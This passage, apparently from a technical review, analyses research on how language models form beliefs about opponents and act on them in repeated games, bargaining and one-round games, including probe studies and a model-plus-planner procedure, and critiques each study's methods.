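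Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so the results for individual pairings are especially uncertain. Against a program that repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one, the newer, advanced Gemini averaged 37.7 points a match and the basic one 29.3. They credit the advanced model's steadier cooperation. But even the best possible strategy against that program averages only about 31 points at this continuation probability, so the advanced model's 20 matches must have run longer than usual. Against grim trigger, the basic model scored higher, averaging 24.6 points to the advanced model's 21.9.

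### The programmed Bayesian player

One of the ten programs is a rough version of the Bayesian player. It assigns probabilities to four strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect), updates them by Bayes' rule after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely strategy.

This falls short of Bayesian-optimal play because the program treats its best guess as certain and never makes a move to learn about its opponent. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to the opponent playing tit-for-tat and 30% to the opponent always cooperating, and the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round. The program assumes it faces tit-for-tat and cooperates, which earns an expected 30 points. Defecting once to see how the opponent responds, and then adapting, would earn about 35.

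Its prior was also poor. Neither always cooperate nor always defect played in the tournaments, and its list omitted most of the players that did, so it lacked a grain of truth about most of its opponents.

The program still did well. In the advanced 10% tournament it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other player, and it tied for the lead when the random player was re-added. In the seventh tournament, it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a random player each started with four copies. The program and Gemini finished with six each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three and the random player with none. The program cooperated after 99.6% of rounds in which both players had cooperated, but after only 3.6% of rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, so against these opponents it behaved much like a strict reciprocator.

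Payne and Alloui-Cros expect further scaling to bring language models closer to this program's results. That would be an improvement for most of the models they tested, but a player with a better list of strategies, or one that planned its tests, should beat the program. Matching the program also wouldn't show that a model infers anything, since a simple reciprocator gets similar results against most of the same opponents.

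### When the future nearly disappears

The 75% tournament separated the two companies' models much more sharply. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, which makes defection the best plan against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and nearly every other opponent. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves, and OpenAI's model in 96%. Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while OpenAI's model was extinct by the third phase. The Bayesian program also went extinct, since it hardly ever had a second move to learn from.

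The two models' average scores per move are close, at 2.21 and 2.17, despite the lopsided result, because the averages cover different phases. OpenAI's model played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators. Gemini's average includes the later phases, when only defectors remained and every move earned 1 point.

Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that OpenAI's model cooperated more when matches were likely to be shorter, up from 87% when the chance of a match ending after each round was 25%. Much of the increase may come from the shorter matches themselves. When matches average 1.3 rounds, most moves are first moves, and a player has nothing to retaliate against yet. Only six times did a match continue after an opponent had exploited the model, and the model defected on the next move in five of them. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when it was told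 in the prompt that the match would probably end after one round.

The written rationales give some idea of why. In one, OpenAI's model noted the 75% chance of the match ending, then argued for cooperating to build trust in case it didn't. In the sample that Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 rationales from this tournament, and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. Gemini cooperated only once in that sample, after miscalculating that the match would last four rounds on average. Cooperating might have been reasonable if that had been true. A single case can't settle whether the written reasoning caused the move, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

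Gemini's result is good evidence of skill at this task, because the stated goal was to maximise points and the model changed its play when the continuation probability changed. The result doesn't show that the model can learn about its opponents, because it had no time to do so.

### The tournament against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a far larger field of 240 classic strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers repeated every pairing 20 times and report that language models matched or outperformed the best classic strategies.

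They also had opponents switch strategy partway through a match. This is a useful test of updating, because a player that has become certain of its opponent's strategy has to notice that the evidence no longer fits. The paper's introduction says that the models adapted less well than humans, but its abstract says that they rivalled or surpassed humans. The paper's table supports the abstract, with the best model recovering in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4.

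Other details make it hard to rely on either version. Singh and colleagues report a human sample of ten people, but state in the checklist at the end of the paper that the research used no human subjects. They do not name the models they tested. Their table also lists an average of 4.25 points for the model against fixed-strategy opponents, with cooperation in 81% of rounds. If these are points per round, the average could not exceed about 3.4 under the payoffs they describe, because a player earns at most 3 in a round in which it cooperates.

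Some of the evidence that the models play well is a count of wins, which is a poor measure in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points even though it never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, whereas a player who always defects never finishes behind.

### A reasoning model in one-round games

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) also uses the catalogue of 144 games. It compares Llama 3.1, two versions of Qwen2.5 (before and after instruction training) and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The models play each game for a single round, so the results concern how well a model works out an unfamiliar set of payoffs, not how well it learns about an opponent.

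The Llama and Qwen models played much as people do. They did best in games where one option was better whatever the opponent chose, and worse as games required more steps of reasoning. GPT-OSS stayed close to the equilibrium throughout. In games with two equilibria, pairs drawn from the Llama and Qwen models coordinated 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 44% to 56% for GPT-OSS and 47% to 53% for people.

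Ferraz and colleagues also estimated how many steps ahead each player seemed to think. On their scale, a level-1 player best-responds to an opponent who picks at random, and a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player. The estimates were near level 1 for people and for the models that answered directly, and about 2.1 for GPT-OSS. The researchers caution that the estimate describes GPT-OSS's choices and doesn't establish how it arrived at them.

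A level-1 player acts on a crude belief about its opponent and has no belief about how the opponent would later respond to its moves. GPT-OSS acted on a better belief about its opponent. Reasoning is the obvious explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because GPT-OSS also comes from a different developer and has a different architecture, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The two Qwen2.5 versions allow a cleaner comparison because they share their original training. They chose almost identically, so instruction training made little difference to how Qwen2.5 played these games.

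### Familiar games

The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most written-about game in social science, so a model might score well by recalling advice about it. Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that the models know this literature, because one of the models helped write the tournament code. They think the models still reasoned, because the training text contained no matches against other language models, models that had read the same literature played differently, and the models' rationales changed with the opponent's moves.

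These points are evidence against a model reciting one remembered strategy. They are weaker evidence against a model remembering many strategies, recognising which one it has met and recalling the standard reply. For example, in the rationale with the arithmetic mistake, Gemini named tit-for-tat and described it as highly effective. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) provides independent evidence that models can handle many such strategies. It reports scores above 85% for the best models on a benchmark built from more than 230 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

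A model can legitimately use strategies it remembers, because a Bayesian player needs a prior and a list of the strategies people commonly use is a good one. But its score is hard to generalise from. A model that does well because it has read about tit-for-tat may do badly in a game nobody has written about, or against an opponent who plays like tit-for-tat for ten rounds and then does something else.

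Rewording the game is only a partial check. Akata and colleagues renamed the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, and GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving in nearly every version. This rules out words like "defect" as the cause, but anyone who has studied the game could still recognize it from the order of the payoffs.

### Size or generation?

The clearest effect of size in these experiments appears in Llama 2, which Akata and colleagues tried at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller versions chose whichever option came first more than 95% of the time, and only the largest went into the main results. Within this family, a model needed more than 13 billion parameters to respond to the game at all. Even the largest version improved little, since it cooperated with an opponent who defected ten times in a row. Size wasn't enough across families either, because Falcon,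 with 40 billion parameters, failed in the same way as the smaller Llamas.

This evidence is from 2023 and concerns models at the small end of the range, so it doesn't show whether a very large model plays better than a large one. The published comparison also left out the models that failed, so its table of five models understates how much play varied.

The two tiers that Payne and Alloui-Cros compared may differ little in size. OpenAI sold GPT-4o mini as a small, cheap model, and it may have been no bigger than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also generate hidden reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4o mini can't, and this might account for some of Gemini's advantage when matches were very short. Training methods and data changed as well. The advanced tier's higher scores therefore can't be attributed to size alone, and they come from only two companies' models, released between 2023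 and 2025 and since superseded.

Scale may improve some parts of rational play and worsen others. Ferraz and colleagues cite a broad evaluation by Bini and colleagues (2026) in which newer or larger models were more rational on tasks about beliefs but less rational on tasks about preferences. If the same holds in repeated games, a newer model might predict its opponent better and still earn fewer points, and its total score would not show the two changes separately.

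Comparisons between generations would be more informative if researchers reused the same prompts and opponents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* reuses an earlier study's protocol for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was run on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test four models released in 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed protocol removes differences in set-up, but the newer models still differ from the older ones in training, reasoning and possibly size.

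## When models fall short, are their beliefs or their choices at fault?

GPT-4 failed to take turns in the football-or-ballet game even though it could predict that its partner would alternate, so its choices were more at fault than its beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this case to what it calls the *knowing-doing gap*. Experiments that examine models' internals have found the same gap elsewhere. Against opponents that choose their moves with fixed probabilities, models that answer without reasoning lose far more points through their choices than through their beliefs. The gap is smaller in at least one newer model, but it widens again in harder games. Wrong beliefs do more damage against opponents that react.

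### Reading a belief from a model's activity

Sobotka and colleagues used three games to look for the gap in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and their weights are public, so researchers can inspect their internal activity.

- In the *matrix games*, each player picks A or B, and the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10. The opponent plays A with the same probability in every round. The model sees the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, which the researchers simulated for both sides, and names its next move.
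- In *Generalized Kuhn Poker*, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins.
- In *The Chameleon*, every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded one such list, $h$, at the last token before the answer, and trained a *linear probe* to estimate the hidden fact from it:

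$$\hat b=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+c).$$

The probe multiplies the numbers by the weights $W$, adds constants $c$, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the matrix games, the researchers fitted the weights on about 2,600 games in which they knew the truth, then tested the probe on 800 others. They did not change the language model. They also asked the model the same question in words.

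The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests: the opponent's odds, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder, untrained readout. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on solved games, while the models answered without seeing any.

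The internal estimates got worse when the models had to combine several steps. When the prompt described two types of opponent and gave each type's odds, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different odds in "red" and "blue" rounds, the probes' accuracy fell below 65%.

### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

A model can have a fairly accurate belief and still revise it badly. To measure this, the researchers compared each change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the prompt says that a type-1 opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and a type-2 opponent plays A with probability 0.63. If $\pi_1(a_t)$ and $\pi_2(a_t)$ are the probabilities that the two types give to the opponent's latest move, the log odds of type 1 should change by

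$$\Lambda_t=\log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)},$$

which is $-0.81$ after an A and $+0.67$ after a B. The change in the model's own belief $\hat b$ is

$$\hat\Delta_t=\log\frac{\hat b_t(1)}{\hat b_t(2)}-\log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(1)}{\hat b_{t-1}(2)}.$$

The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* for round $t$ is the correlation between $\hat\Delta_t$ and $\Lambda_t$ across many games. It equals 1 if the model's changes are proportional to the correct ones, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

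| Probability of type 1 | At the start | After an A | After a B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian** | 50% | 31% | 46% |
| **Model that updates half as far** | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The model in the bottom row would still have a coefficient of 1, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. The researchers therefore also report the slope of the line relating the model's updates to the correct ones, which would be 0.5 for this model and 1 for a Bayesian.

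Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the coefficient for ordinary text and found that it rose with size in models of up to 14 billion parameters, though every model updated too little. Sobotka and colleagues extended it to games. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs were much more coherent than their stated ones. But the coefficient fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games started near 1 and then dropped, so its later updates went in roughly the right direction but were too small.

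These two declines may have the same cause. If the updates shrink while the random error in them stays the same, the correlation falls too. Small late updates also lower payoffs only slightly in these games. After seven Bs and three As, a Bayesian already gives type 1 a probability of about 90%, and one more move rarely changes the best response. Small updates would lower payoffs more against an opponent who changed strategy in round 15.

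### What better choices would have earned

The most informative test compares three scores in the matrix games: what the model earned, what it would have earned by best-responding to the belief in its internal activity, and what it would have earned by best-responding to the true odds of the opponent's moves. The figures below are calculated from the published results for Llama, on a scale where random choice is 0 and the best response to the true odds is 100.

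| | Score |
|---|---|
| **Choosing at random** | 0 |
| **Llama's own play** | 34.4 |
| **Best response to Llama's internal belief** | 97.5 |
| **Best response to the true odds** | 100 |

Acting optimally on its belief would therefore have gained Llama 96.2% of the possible improvement over its actual play. The payoff-gap formula attributes about 2.5 points of the shortfall to Llama's beliefs and 63 to how it acted on them. The 2.5 points overstate the loss from beliefs, since a Bayesian player wouldn't know the true odds either. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the models' stated beliefs.

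Best-responding to the internal belief would have raised the three models' payoffs in about 95% of games. This figure compares the best response with the probabilities a model gave its two options, so a model that put 90% on the better option still counts as having lost something. It doesn't mean the models picked the wrong option in 95% of games, which would have left them far below random choice. Llama's 34.4 is a better guide to the size of the problem. It corresponds to putting about 67% probability on the better option, with higher-stakes games weighted more heavily.

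Many of these games hardly test a model's beliefs, because random payoffs give a one-in-two chance that the same option is better whatever the opponent does. In the researchers' sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. No belief about the opponent could justify choosing A, so a model that chooses it hasn't failed to use its belief.

One cause is a preference for the letter A. The model often gave A more than 90% probability when A was the better option, but gave B much less when B was better. The preference stayed with A even when B was listed first. This is a very basic failure of skill, but it may not explain everything. Concern for the other player's points could also lower a model's score, even though the prompt specified that all players want to maximise their own.

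The researchers also wrote the internal belief into the prompt. This changed the models' moves a lot and reduced the letter preference, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. These models seem to have had trouble using a belief to calculate the better move, which here required weighting two payoffs by two probabilities and comparing the results. GPT-5.4 did far better with a supplied belief in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, though that was a different task.

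### What a probe can show

A probe shows that information about the opponent is present in a model's activity, but not that the model believes it in the everyday sense. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract just before the model acts, and they don't assume that the model uses it.

The probe might be doing the inference itself. To check, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw payoffs and moves instead of on Llama's activity. This predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so Llama must have done some of that inference. But it came close to the probe at estimating the opponent's odds, which mostly requires counting past moves. The payoff comparison relies on this estimate, so it shows that Llama failed to use information that was easy to get from the prompt.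 It is weaker evidence that Llama made a sophisticated inference and then ignored it.

Another possibility is that the probe picks up only part of what drives the model's choice. The researchers pushed the models' internal activity toward a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the models' play toward what it would have been against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The effect was weaker in the other games, and gpt-oss was near chance in poker.

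This leaves open where the failure happens. The model might turn a good belief into a bad move, or it might base its move on something broader that only partly includes the good estimate. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a gap between belief and action, because either way the model didn't make full use of an accurate estimate that was available. That seems right for predicting how well a model will play, but someone trying to fix the model would need to know which failure occurred.

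A player can also choose well without a good belief, as tit-for-tat shows. *Position* (2024) criticises existing tests of whether models understand other agents. It separates predicting a partner from adapting to one, and reports that a trained reasoning model was better at adapting.

### Do the gaps shrink in stronger models?

Model size made little difference to the accuracy of beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest was the most accurate on average, but which of the two smaller models was more accurate varied by test. Versions of the 8B and 14B models without instruction training showed the same broad patterns, so instruction training isn't the main cause of the difference between internal and stated beliefs. The size comparison covered only beliefs, so it doesn't show whether larger models are better at acting on them.

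The researchers also tested three commercial models: GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026). They had no access to these models' internal activity, so they could use only the beliefs the models stated. All except GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering.

Reasoning helped with beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude stated much more accurate beliefs in nearly every test. They also identified opponents more often when the types differed by round colour, whereas the other models did worse in that case. Their coherence still declined over the rounds, but more slowly. They mostly lost the preference for one letter, while GPT-5.4 mini still had one, but for B instead.

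The evidence on choices comes from GPT-5.4 mini alone. Best-responding to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-option games, compared with 28.1% of three-option games. The researchers take this to mean that newer models are closing the gap in the simplest games but not in more complex ones.

The third option might matter so much because it makes it less likely that one option is best whatever the opponent does. If the payoffs are random, that chance falls from one half when both players have two options to one ninth when both have three. A player can do well in many of the two-option games by comparing payoffs alone, but in most of the three-option games it also needs a belief about what the opponent will do. So GPT-5.4 mini's low figure in two-option games may be due as much to the games as to any improvement in using beliefs.

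Greater capability therefore narrows the gaps, but the clearest gains come from reasoning and newer releases, not from size. This study did not measure how many points a reasoning model loses by failing to act on its beliefs, which is the number that matters most for current systems.

### Opponents that react

The opponents in the matrix games never react to the model's moves, and the model sees their moves whichever option it picks. A player with good beliefs can therefore play these games perfectly while considering only the current round. This means a model could close the whole gap that Sobotka and colleagues measured and still be poor at long-run planning.

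Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube come closer to testing this, because two of their five opponents react. They interrupted the reasoning of their 14-billion-parameter model after each sentence and asked it to name its opponent and choose a move. The table compares the model's answers before and after reasoning.

| Opponent | Correctly identified: before, after | Probability of the optimal move: before, after |
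|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| **Always defect** | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| **Random** | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| **Grim trigger** | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Before reasoning, the model gave cooperation a probability of roughly 70% against every opponent except grim trigger, for which the probability can't be determined from the table. Its good result against tit-for-tat at that stage was therefore luck. After reasoning, it leaned toward defection against every opponent. The high figure for grim trigger is misleading because it mostly covers rounds after the model's first defection, when defecting was already the right move.

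The model's beliefs clearly affected its play against tit-for-tat. It tended to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly and to defect when it didn't. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The error also reinforced itself, because tit-for-tat answered the model's defections with its own and so looked increasingly like a player who always defects. The model's average probability on tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

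But wrong beliefs don't explain every failure. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect look identical. Suppose a player gives each of them a probability of one third. It could cooperate once, defect in the next round while checking whether the opponent cooperates in return, and settle into cooperation if so. With the 70% continuation probability in the prompt, this plan earns about 3.9 points on average from then on, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. A model that keeps defecting here may have good reason to be uncertain, but it is still choosing the worse plan.

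### Knowing what the other side wants

Bargaining also requires planning, because a concession is only worth making if it gains something later. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models reason before they answer. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and each had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice to use it for their own gain.

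When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did no better, even though a seller who knows what the buyer wants should be able to charge for it. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal), the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. Over 100 negotiations, chance could explain the seller's loss, but it is a less likely explanation for the buyer's gain, which was almost the same size with DeepSeek-R1.

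The models' written reasoning shows that they had taken in the information. When the prompt listed the seller's priorities, more than 70% of the priorities that Qwen buyers attributed to the seller by the middle of a negotiation were correct. This was an easy test because the buyers had the list, but models without it also did better than chance, so they could infer some of the other side's priorities from the conversation.

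The problem was in the offers. When a Qwen agent moved toward what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained little or nothing on its own top priorities in the same offer, and often lost ground on them. The final price of a sedan depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to write down what it would give and what it wanted in return didn't make the deals more efficient. In one example, each offer made sense alone, but the two together made no progress. The buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a higher trade-in value, and the seller replied by offering accessories in exchange for lowering the trade-in value again.

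Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models cannot turn what they know about the other side into a strategy over several turns. But the models' dispositions could explain part of the result. Qwen sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted, while Qwen buyers held out against sellers, even though the same model played both roles with nearly the same instructions. A general inability to plan would not obviously produce that difference, but a learned tendency for sellers to please customers might. The prompt also told both sides that making a deal was important. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles, so the tendency varies between models.

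## Can prompting or training bring models closer to Bayesian play?

Both prompting and training can bring models closer to Bayesian play under favourable conditions. Models often have more information about an opponent than they use, so one remedy is to let a program do the planning. With this help, a 27-billion-parameter model kept up cooperation that it didn't keep up alone, although the prompt had told it which cooperative strategy to expect. Training can also help. Small networks trained against a varied pool of partners learned to identify what kind of partner they faced during a match and to cooperate with each other.

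### Posterior-sampling best response

Kang's procedure, called *posterior-sampling best response*, divides the work between a model and a program. Each round has three steps.

1. The model reads the rules, the record of play and a list of possible opponent strategies, and names one strategy from the list.
2. A program takes a list of candidate replies and simulates how each would do from here on if the opponent followed the named strategy.
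3. The program picks the reply with the highest simulated value and plays its move for this round.

In the first step, the prompt instructs the model to score every strategy from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the record, turn the scores into probabilities, and draw one strategy at random with those odds. If the posterior on tit-for-tat is 90%, the model should name tit-for-tat nine times out of ten. But the model returns only the strategy's name, so the output doesn't show whether the draw followed the scores. The prompt also states that the opponent may change strategy and that recent behaviour should then take priority, which isn't how a Bayesian would learn about a fixed strategy.

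Kang uses random draws because language models produce their answers by sampling, and experiments such as Yamin and colleagues' suggest that models don't reliably choose the best action given their stated beliefs. In this procedure, the model only has to produce a plausible guess, and the program does the optimizing.

### The cost of acting on one guess

A player who acts on a single guess ignores the rest of its posterior. Kang proves a limit on how much this can cost. Scale the payoffs so that each round is worth between 0 and 1, and let $p_s$ be the posterior probability of strategy $s$. The loss, expressed as an average per round, is then at most

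$$D=1-\sum_s p_s^2.$$

For a player who gives one strategy 90% probability and another 10%, the limit is $1-(0.81+0.01)=0.18$. It falls to 0.02 at 99% and 1%, and is 0.5 at 50% each.

The formula is the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. The first draw is the strategy the player plans for. The second represents the opponent's real strategy, which from the player's point of view is like another draw from the same posterior. The player loses nothing if the two match, because it has planned for the right opponent, and at most 1 if they differ.

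This limit applies to a player who draws once and then carries out the resulting plan. Kang's implementation draws again every round, which can make a large difference. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9, suppose there is a 10% chance that the opponent always cooperates and a 90% chance that it retaliates. In this game, a loss of 0.18 corresponds to 9 points. The table gives expected totals for different forms of retaliation.

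| | Tit-for-tat or always cooperate | Grim trigger or always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian-optimal** | 31.2 | 30 |
| **Plan for the likeliest strategy** | 30 | 30 |
| **Draw once and keep to the plan** | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| **Draw again every round** | 30.6 | 23.5 |

Mutual cooperation leaves the posterior at 90/10, so a player who draws from it again every round has a 10% chance of defecting each time and a 65% chance of defecting at least once within ten rounds. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation once the player does, so these accidental tests lose few points, and they sometimes reveal a partner the player can exploit. The player therefore does slightly better than one who always cooperates. Against the mix with grim trigger, the same habit loses 6.5 points on average.

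### When play converges

Kang proves that players who use posterior-sampling best response eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. For any small $\varepsilon$, after some round, the probabilities of their future moves are within $\varepsilon$ of those in some equilibrium where no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The distance measure gives each further round half the weight of the one before, so two forecasts that agree for the next seven rounds and then differ completely are still within 1% of each other.

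The proof needs several assumptions.

- The game isn't one of the MM\* games that Norman identified, such as rock-paper-scissors.
- Each player considers a finite list of opponent strategies, and the list includes the one the opponent really uses.
- Each player's posterior settles on the true strategy or on strategies equivalent to it. Two strategies are equivalent if every plan the player could follow from here on would earn the same against both.
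- Each player carries out the plan that it has selected.

Under these assumptions, the loss from sampling is at most twice the posterior probability of strategies that aren't equivalent to the true one, and this probability shrinks to zero.

Kang's identifiability requirement, that the posterior must settle, rules out some natural lists of strategies. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same while both players cooperate, but they respond differently to defection. If a player's list contains both and nobody ever defects, the player's posterior never settles. Kang meets the requirement by using short lists of deterministic strategies and leaving out any that would duplicate the cooperative strategy. Kang notes that the list used in the program's simulations may be broader than those the claim covers.

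A list also can't easily include the opponent's true strategy when both players use the procedure. The true strategy is then the whole procedure of drawing a strategy from the list and replying to it, and its moves can vary from draw to draw until the posterior settles. A short list of strategies that never randomize includes this procedure only if it happens to behave exactly like one of them. Kang correctly points out that even an opponent who learns follows a fixed rule that maps histories to probabilities over moves, but that rule still has to be on the list. Nachbar raised this difficulty about Bayesian players in general, and Kang's proof avoids it by assuming that the finite list includes the true strategy.

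Even when the theorem applies, the players may settle into permanent mutual defection, since that is an equilibrium too.

Kang also proves a more limited result for predict-then-act prompting, in which the model predicts the opponent's next move and then replies to it. If every player has a grain of truth and replies optimally to its single most likely prediction, play eventually settles into equilibria of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

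### Five games against a copy

Kang tested the procedure with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model from 2026. Two fresh copies of the model played each other in five games, with 20 matches for each game and method. Every match lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The results cover rounds 190 to 200.

| Game | Equilibrium of a single round | Cooperative path |
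|---|---|---|
| **Football or ballet** | Both choose the same outing | One outing every time, or taking turns |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| **Promotions** | Both shops run a promotion | The shops take turns |
| **Samaritan** | The helper helps, the recipient shirks | The helper helps, the recipient works |
| **Lemons** | The seller offers low quality, the buyer refuses | The seller offers high quality, the buyer buys |

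Besides the sampling procedure, Kang tested the model with predict-then-act prompting and with direct answers, for which Kang switched off its usual reasoning. The model received the same rules, record of play and descriptions of strategies under all three methods.

In the first experiment, a round counted as a success if the moves matched either column of the table. Every method scored 100% in every game, except that direct answers scored 0% in the lemons game. The success criterion is easy to meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model pass whenever they make the same move. In the Samaritan game, they pass whenever the helper helps, which is the helper's better move whatever the recipient does.

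The second experiment counted only one cooperative path for each game. The prompt described the strategy that produces this path, including how it punishes defection, and told the model to strongly expect its opponent to follow that strategy. The third experiment used the same paths but hid the payoffs. Each player saw only its own points after each round, with random noise added, and had to infer the payoffs from them. In this experiment, the sampling procedure drew a possible payoff table as well as an opponent strategy. The figures show how often play followed the path.

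| | Sampling, known payoffs | Sampling, hidden payoffs | Predict-then-act, hidden payoffs | Direct answers, hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Football or ballet** | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| **Promotions** | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| **Samaritan** | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| **Lemons** | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

With known payoffs, predict-then-act prompting and direct answers scored 0% in all five games.

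### How much of this did the model do?

The recommendation alone doesn't explain the contrast, because the two methods that scored zero also had it in their prompts. They lacked a program to work out the consequences. This is consistent with Sobotka and colleagues' finding that models lose more through their choices than through their beliefs, at least when they answer without reasoning.

But the experiment hardly tests whether the model can learn about an opponent. If the model ignored the record and named the recommended strategy every round, the program would look for the best reply to that strategy. The recommended strategies are meant to form an equilibrium, so the best reply is to keep to the cooperative path, and both copies would do so for the whole match. A model that learned nothing could therefore score 100%. Kang similarly describes the test as a check on whether the model can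 carry out a cooperative strategy once given favourable beliefs. A more demanding test would use opponents who depart from the recommended strategy and measure whether the model's guesses change.

Kang attributes the zeros to short-sightedness, which is a good explanation for the prisoner's dilemma but not for the football-or-ballet game. In that game, a player who expects its partner to follow the recommended path does best by following it too, even if it considers only the current round. The model must have failed either to adopt the suggested belief or to act on it, and short-sightedness explains neither failure.

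A player can also sometimes do better by leaving the recommended path. In the Samaritan game, the recipient gets −1 a round on the cooperative path but 0 when it shirks and the helper still helps, so it gains by ignoring the recommendation as long as the helper doesn't punish it. Kang's scores measure agreement with a chosen equilibrium, so they can't be read as payoff gaps.

The list of possible payoff tables also made the hidden payoffs easier to infer. Each table shifted the true payoff for each outcome by one of nine evenly spaced amounts, ranging from two standard deviations of the noise below it to two above. The true table was therefore always at the centre of the list. A game with four outcomes has 6,561 possible tables, but a player who gave them all equal weight and took the average would have the right payoffs before the first round.

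Finally, the comparison leaves out the condition that matters most for scaling, in which the same model reasons freely without a program. The direct answers came from the model with its reasoning switched off. The experiment also tested only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models need the program less. It is good evidence that a modest model can take part in long-run planning when software does the calculation, but weak evidence that the model plans that way on its own.

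### Refining a choice through simulated play

Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, also paired a language model with a simulator, but for single-round games. Their main experiments used Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. They asked it for a move many times and treated the frequencies of its answers as a strategy. In one method, they then drew a move from this strategy, told the model that its opponent would probably play it, and asked for a reply. A program scored several of these replies against the earlier strategy, and the ones that won most often made up the next version of the strategy.

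They tried three ways of choosing what the model should reply to:

- **The latest version only.**
- **An even mix of all earlier versions.** Game theorists call this approach *fictitious play*.
- **An equilibrium of the moves found so far.** Here the program adds the model's most common reply to the set of moves and calculates the equilibrium again.

Llama played Colonel Blotto poorly without help. In this game, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Of the 13 allocations Llama used most often, 12 were easy to beat. The two it used most left two battlefields empty, so they could draw at best. Asking Llama to think about its opponent first improved its results somewhat, but its play still wasn't consistently strong.

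Kempinski and colleagues measured each final strategy by its *exploitability*, which is how much a player could gain by switching to the best reply to it, so lower is better. Besides Colonel Blotto, the table includes a game in which two tennis coaches choose the order of their players, and an auction in which everyone pays their bid, including the losers.

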